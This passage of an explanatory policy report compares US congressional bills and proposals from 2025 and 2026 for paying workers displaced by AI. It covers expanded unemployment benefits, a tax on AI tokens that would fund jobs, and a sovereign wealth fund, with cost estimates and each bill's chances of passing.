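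An automatic trigger based on unemployment would mostly miss this shift, because most of the people affected would leave the labor force. In the third scenario, unemployment is one point higher after ten years, and the share of adults in the labor force falls by a point. In the fourth, unemployment rises by two points and participation falls by four over three decades. Dynan and colleagues also suggest a trigger based on capital's share of national income, which would start public purchases of company shares. That would address the cause of the problem in the fourth scenario, but it would not help officials identify who needed money.

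Faster growth improves the budget in every scenario, though debt still ends up higher than today. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. Retirees' benefits, for example, rise only with prices after the first payment. The projected saving is therefore largely policy drift. Dynan and colleagues doubt that all of it would happen, because Congress has historically kept taxes and much of its spending roughly stable relative to GDP.

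The fourth scenario has twice the productivity growth of the second but the same debt, because the government taxes capital more lightly than labor. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of about 15% on the extra capital income, compared with 25.9% on the top fifth's overall income. If the same gains went to the top fifth as a mix of wages and profits, debt would fall to 81% of GDP.

None of these figures includes the cost of new support. By the end of the fourth scenario, GDP is 35% above its baseline, and a 15% tax on the extra income would raise about 5% of baseline GDP. Paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, or roughly a sixth of GDP today. Even allowing for 30 years of growth, Congress could not fund payments of that size from AI's gains without taxing capital more heavily or owning part of it.

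## Bills and plans of 2025 and 2026: who would be paid, when and from what

By December 2026, no federal law paid anyone for losing a job to AI. Members of Congress had introduced or drafted about a dozen bills on the subject, many of them focused on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The bills that would pay workers build on unemployment insurance (UI), create a new benefit for people displaced by AI, or give the whole public a share of AI companies' wealth. The table lists the four with the most funding.

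| Bill and sponsors | Who would get money | Amount and duration | Trigger | Source of money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden, Schumer, Bennet, Warren) | Unemployed people, including gig workers; more for those displaced by AI | State benefits with federal minimums; extra support during retraining | Up to 52 weeks of benefits at 8.5% unemployment | Tax on data centers, in a separate bill | Draft, October 2026 |
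| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | People on UI; people in training and service jobs | At least 75% of the old wage for 26 weeks | None | Taxes on AI use, digital advertising and excess AI profits | Introduced September 2026 |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | People hired into the jobs it funds | Wages | Tax rate rises with unemployment above 5% | Tax on AI companies | Introduced August 2026 |
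| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | Everyone, if Congress votes to pay them | A share of 5% of the fund's value each year | None | Half the stock of large AI companies | Introduced June 2026 |

All of these expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Bigger unemployment benefits

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released his draft on October 23. It would require every state to meet federal minimum standards for benefits, as Nixon proposed in 1973, and would make benefits last longer in a downturn, according to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Even a modest minimum would raise benefits in the states that pay least. If Florida had to pay for 26 weeks instead of 12, the worker in the earlier examples who gets $275 a week could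 collect $7,150 instead of $3,300.

The draft expands a 2025 bill by Wyden and Michael Bennet that included a Jobseeker Allowance for unemployed people outside ordinary UI, such as the self-employed and people looking for a first job, according to Senator Bennet's office (2025). The bill tracker BillTrack50 lists the allowance as starting at $250 a week in 2027 and rising when unemployment is high. The new draft keeps an allowance of this kind. At $250 a week, the jobless 23-year-old graduate from the previous section would get $6,500 over six months, where today's programs pay nothing. The freelance translator still earns about $385 a week. Under the 2025 bill, some earnings would not count when the allowance is calculated, and the translator's payment would depend on how much is excluded.

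Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. The national rate has been that high in only four periods since the Second World War: the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after the 2008 financial crisis, and the spring and summer of 2020. In the worst of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, unemployment would rise only from today's 4% to 6%. The full 52 weeks would therefore help in a crash but probably not in a slow decline in employment, unless the job losses were concentrated in a few states and the rule used state rates.

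A bill from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would raise weekly UI benefits to at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The table shows what that would mean for four workers from the earlier examples, assuming no dollar cap applies.

| Worker | Maximum UI now | Maximum UI at 75% of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, earned $52,000 | $275 a week, $3,300 in total | $750 a week, $19,500 in total |
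| Texas, earned $52,000 | $520 a week, $13,520 in total | $750 a week, $19,500 in total |
| Texas, claims manager, earned $80,000 | $605 a week, $15,730 in total | $1,154 a week, $30,000 in total |
| Texas, programmer, earned $104,000 | $605 a week, $15,730 in total | $1,500 a week, $39,000 in total |

Better-paid workers would gain most in Texas, because the state's cap limits their benefits today. That suits job losses from AI better than those from past shocks, since many of the jobs exposed to AI are professional ones. The proposal would also be the largest permanent increase in unemployment insurance benefits since the program began, and some people would take longer to find work. States could probably manage the calculation if they had time to prepare, which they lacked in 2020.

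Kelly would pay for this from an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it from the three new taxes. If the average claimant gained $230 a week for 16 weeks, the same weekly gain as the Texas worker on $52,000, the $30 billion would cover about eight million claims. That assumes none of it went to the grants and small-business programs that would share the fund. After that, the fund would depend on the taxes, and Kelly's office did not immediately tell Roll Call how much they would raise. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it, but *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a list from his office, includes the Teamsters, the American Federation of Teachers and Gene Sperling. Sperling particularly likes the bill's national service jobs, which could give paid experience to people who can't find a first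 job.

Wyden put his tax in a separate draft. It would charge data center operators an excise tax and take away several of their tax breaks, including faster write-offs for new equipment. Congress could therefore pass either the benefits or the tax changes without the other.

Taxes on technology companies also don't fix a weakness in the existing system. AI Frontiers notes that caps limit how far an employer's UI tax rises after layoffs, so companies that lay off many people may not cover the cost. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with software would pay for a data center tax only through a higher price for the software.

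Policy groups that prefer general repairs have continued to publish proposals. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for better support for people who lose a job "for any reason". Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from November 2026, argues that Congress should not wait until AI's effects are clearer.

### Aid reserved for workers displaced by AI

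Besides repairing UI, Wyden's draft would create a program for one cause of job loss. He calls it Transition Wages, though it is income support for people in training, not pay for work. Blake reports that displaced workers could get up to 26 extra weeks of support while they retrain. She also mentions income support lasting up to two years, citing Roll Call, and a pilot program to help with tuition. If the weekly amount matched UI, the Texas worker on $520 a week would get $13,520 from 26 extra weeks and $54,080 from two years. At the same weekly rate, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered up to $67,600 over 130 weeks, including UI.

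Such a program would share TAA's main problem, because officials would have to decide who counts as displaced by AI. Since March 2025, New York has required employers that report a mass layoff to the state to say whether automation or AI was a reason, and almost none said yes in the first year. Some were no doubt telling the truth, but companies have little to gain from saying yes. If a yes entitled their former employees to six more months of income, employers might say it too readily, and the program would cover nearly everyone laid off by companies willing to say yes.

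Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, was preparing two bills in February 2026, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). One would tax AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits, and subsidize state and local governments that hired displaced workers. The other would take effect if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. It would require regulators and grant programs to put employment first in their decisions, but would not pay anyone directly. If unemployment rose slowly, it could reach 5.5% long before the 8.5% in Wyden's draft.

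Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would instead use the existing training system. His *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would rewrite part of the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act and set up a national board to support training and education as employers adopt AI. Displaced workers could take courses under the act, but its purpose is not to replace lost pay.

Outside Congress, the economist Robert Litan estimates the cost of his own plan in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by Brookings. In 2001 he and Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance for displaced workers in general, but Congress adopted a version the following year only as part of TAA. It might narrow his new plan in a similar way.

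Different senators have taken up separate parts of Marinescu's two-part design. Wyden's draft, which offers longer benefits and help with retraining, resembles the insurance she proposes for a short shock. Sanders's fund could pay something like the dividend she wants for a lasting one. No bill combines the two and would switch from insurance to a dividend as jobs became scarce. The sponsors of the four main bills also don't advertise wage insurance, even though the evidence for it is better than the evidence for TAA's training.

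Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, would have unions run the insurance. Denmark, Sweden and Finland have a similar system, in which unions are closely tied to government-subsidized unemployment funds and workers have often joined a union along with its fund. The appeal is as much political as practical, because a union's staff and members would have a reason to defend a fund it ran. But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and the share is lower in most of the office jobs that AI threatens.

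### Jobs paid for by a tax on AI

Representative Greg Casar's bill would enact the plan he published earlier in 2026. It would create a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, modeled on the New Deal agency with the same initials. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and colleges, which would hire people to build housing, repair infrastructure and care for children and older people, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Unemployed people would have no right to these jobs and would need to live near a grant recipient to get one.

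Under the bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), AI companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of the tokens (small units of text that AI models process) they sell or 3% of their AI revenue. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as it rises. A company that runs a freely downloadable model itself would pay only if it used the model to cut labor costs, which again raises the question of what caused a layoff.

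At its starting rate, the tax would raise $3 billion from each $100 billion of AI revenue, enough to pay for 40,000 jobs at the $75,000 per job Sperling assumes. In Dynan and colleagues' third scenario, about 3 million people are out of work because of AI, and employing them all would cost $225 billion a year. Even if AI revenue reached $500 billion, the tax rate would have to be 45% to cover that. The bill would pay for a visible start on a jobs program, but mass employment would also require money from general taxes.

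The tax could raise a lot of money even if the predictions of mass job losses are wrong, because AI companies could earn a great deal by helping people who keep their jobs. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, argues that it would raise little in that case. Raising more than displaced workers need would be a better mistake than raising too little.

The U.S. House of Representatives sent the bill to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee. Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs joined Casar in introducing it, and Ro Khanna signed on two weeks later, according to the tracker PolicyRisk.

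Elizabeth Warren has made a similar case in TIME. Common Dreams reports that she would tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centers use, and spend the money on free education, apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and stronger UI. Her plan is more a list of priorities than a program with eligibility rules. Only the UI part has reached draft legislation, through her support for Wyden's proposal.

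### A share of AI companies for everyone

Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. Each would have to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half the company, so an investor who had owned 10% would own 5%. This tax, paid in shares, covers chips, data centers and advanced robotics as well as AI models, so it partly addresses Leicht and Ball's objection that the profits may end up with chip makers. Ordinary companies that made money by using AI would still owe nothing. Firms with other lines of business would have to split off the AI part, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

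Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment, "in such manner as Congress may provide." No one would be entitled to a particular amount. If the fund held shares worth $2 trillion (an invented figure), the yearly draw would be $100 billion, or about $290 per resident if all of it went to direct payments.

Even that sum might be hard to collect. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares, and young technology companies rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have little cash to distribute for years unless the commission running it chose to sell.

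The commission would also elect directors to the companies' boards. These directors would have to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even when that reduced profits, and Sanders says they could stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. The more job losses they prevented, the fewer people would need the payments, but the shares would probably be worth less and the payments smaller.

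The Alaska Permanent Fund is one of the bill's models, but the bill leaves even more to legislators because it has no equivalent of Alaska's dividend formula, which people can point to when politicians ignore it.

Sanders also quotes OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk in support of his idea, but none of them accepts a tax of half a company's stock in the statements he quotes. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when Osmonbekov, writing for Fortune, asked whether they supported AI taxes or public ownership. By late September Sanders had no co-sponsors.

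Donald Trump has suggested that the public could receive part of the federal government's stakes in AI companies, but this has not led to any payment. His administration can acquire shares without a new law, as it did in August 2025 when it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel, largely by converting grants that Congress had already approved. The government kept those shares, and residents received nothing. Giving AI shares to more than 300 million people would almost certainly require Congress to decide who qualified and whether they could sell.

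### What both parties have backed

The proposals with Republican sponsors cost far less and pay displaced workers little or nothing. In GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, Mittal and Manning review six bipartisan bills that would fund data, pilot programs and grants, and give employers tax credits. They call the bills "first steps" and question whether such programs could grow quickly enough if AI's effects were faster or more severe than those of past technologies.

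The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, backed by Republicans Jim Banks and Jon Husted and Democrats Maggie Hassan and John Hickenlooper, is typical. It would have the government track layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, improve its forecasts for each occupation and study a rapid retraining program. Banks and Hickenlooper pressed for it at a Senate subcommittee hearing in July 2026, where experts said they expected AI to change people's tasks more than cause mass unemployment, according to an article republished by Banks's office (2026).

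Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies and federal agencies report AI's effects on their workforce (Bloomberg Government, *Companies to Publicly Report AI Job Loss Under Bipartisan Bill*, 2025). The reports would depend on what employers were willing to admit, which is the difficulty New York has had.

Surveys and occupational statistics look more useful. Dynan and colleagues suggest paying wage insurance on evidence of structural change, and officials would need recent, detailed figures to do that. In that sense the PREPARE Act would lay groundwork for wage insurance, though its Republican sponsors have not proposed it.

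Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give employers a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per worker a year. An employer would have to spend about $8,333 on a worker to get the full amount. The credit would help workers whose employers want to keep them. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* also lists training first, but it proposes larger changes to UI as well.

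Training appeals to both parties for much the same reasons it did in the TAA era. It costs less than replacing wages, employers like it, and politicians don't have to defend paying people who aren't working. But a 52-year-old with a mortgage can't take a long course without an income, and the bipartisan bills mostly leave that problem to state unemployment insurance.

### What has become law

In this period, Congress came closest to helping displaced workers in the 2025 tax law, which was not about AI. The law lets students with low incomes use federal Pell Grants, from July 2026, for job-training courses lasting 8 to 15 weeks. Someone displaced by AI might qualify, but the grant pays for the course and not for rent. Such short courses may also not raise earnings for long, since in Hyman's study of TAA, earnings gains faded in states where training was short.

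The same law created investment accounts for children, known as Trump Accounts, with a $1,000 federal deposit for each citizen born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into funds that track the stock market, and the child generally can't withdraw it before turning 18. Congress has enacted nothing closer to a public stake in company profits. The accounts resemble the universal accounts Anthropic wants, but they will pay nothing to a worker who loses a job in 2027.

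In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House told the Labor Department to use existing discretionary money for rapid retraining of people whose jobs AI affects, and to help states work out which of those people already qualify for aid as dislocated workers. The plan came with no new appropriation and offered services, not cash.

So far, support for displaced workers has continued to arrive piecemeal and under other labels. These workers may benefit from the new measures as low-income students, and their newborns may benefit as investors, but Congress has added no income support for people who have lost their jobs. A bipartisan nonprofit started in June 2026 to help Americans who are out of work because of AI, according to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). New York's question to employers still only collects information.

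### Prospects from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Blake wrote in October that Wyden's draft might face long odds in a Republican-controlled Finance Committee, but Wyden is now in line to chair that committee, which handles both tax law and UI. Of the four main bills, his has the best prospects of a hearing and a vote, because the party's Senate leader supports it and much of it has been around for years.

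Wyden's bill would be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Congress can avoid that with budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures that needs only a majority, as Democrats did for the American Rescue Plan in 2021. Joe Biden signed that law, but Trump can veto Wyden's bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Reconciliation also excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget, so some of the rules Wyden wants to impose on states might have to be dropped.

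Trump's record doesn't suggest that he would refuse all income support. He signed the CARES Act, ordered a benefit supplement himself when talks in Congress failed, and sent billions to farmers. Each time, the money was temporary and he could take credit for it. Permanent federal standards for state UI offer him much less, and a new tax on AI companies would conflict with his administration's efforts to speed up the industry. Casar's and Sanders's bills therefore have very little chance before 2029, and even then most Democrats might not vote for the Sanders bill.

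The PREPARE Act and the tax credit for AI training are the most likely to become law, because Republicans already sponsor them and they cost little. Passing them could make further action less likely for a while, if members of both parties could tell voters they had dealt with AI and jobs.

A larger measure has a better chance as part of a tax deal. The 2025 law's tax breaks for tips, overtime and older people expire after 2028, and Trump will want to extend them. Democrats could ask for a Jobseeker Allowance or a national minimum for UI in exchange. The Earned Income Tax Credit grew through similar bargains in years when it wasn't a campaign issue. But Democrats would have many other demands, including on health care, and jobless workers have seldom come first in such negotiations.

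A recession would change these odds more than the election has. Congress has extended unemployment benefits during or soon after downturns under presidents of both parties, and Wyden's draft would already be before the right committee when it did so again. The longer benefits would probably pass quickly, with an end date. Congress could more easily drop the minimum standards and the help for freelancers and first-time job seekers, as it did after the pandemic.
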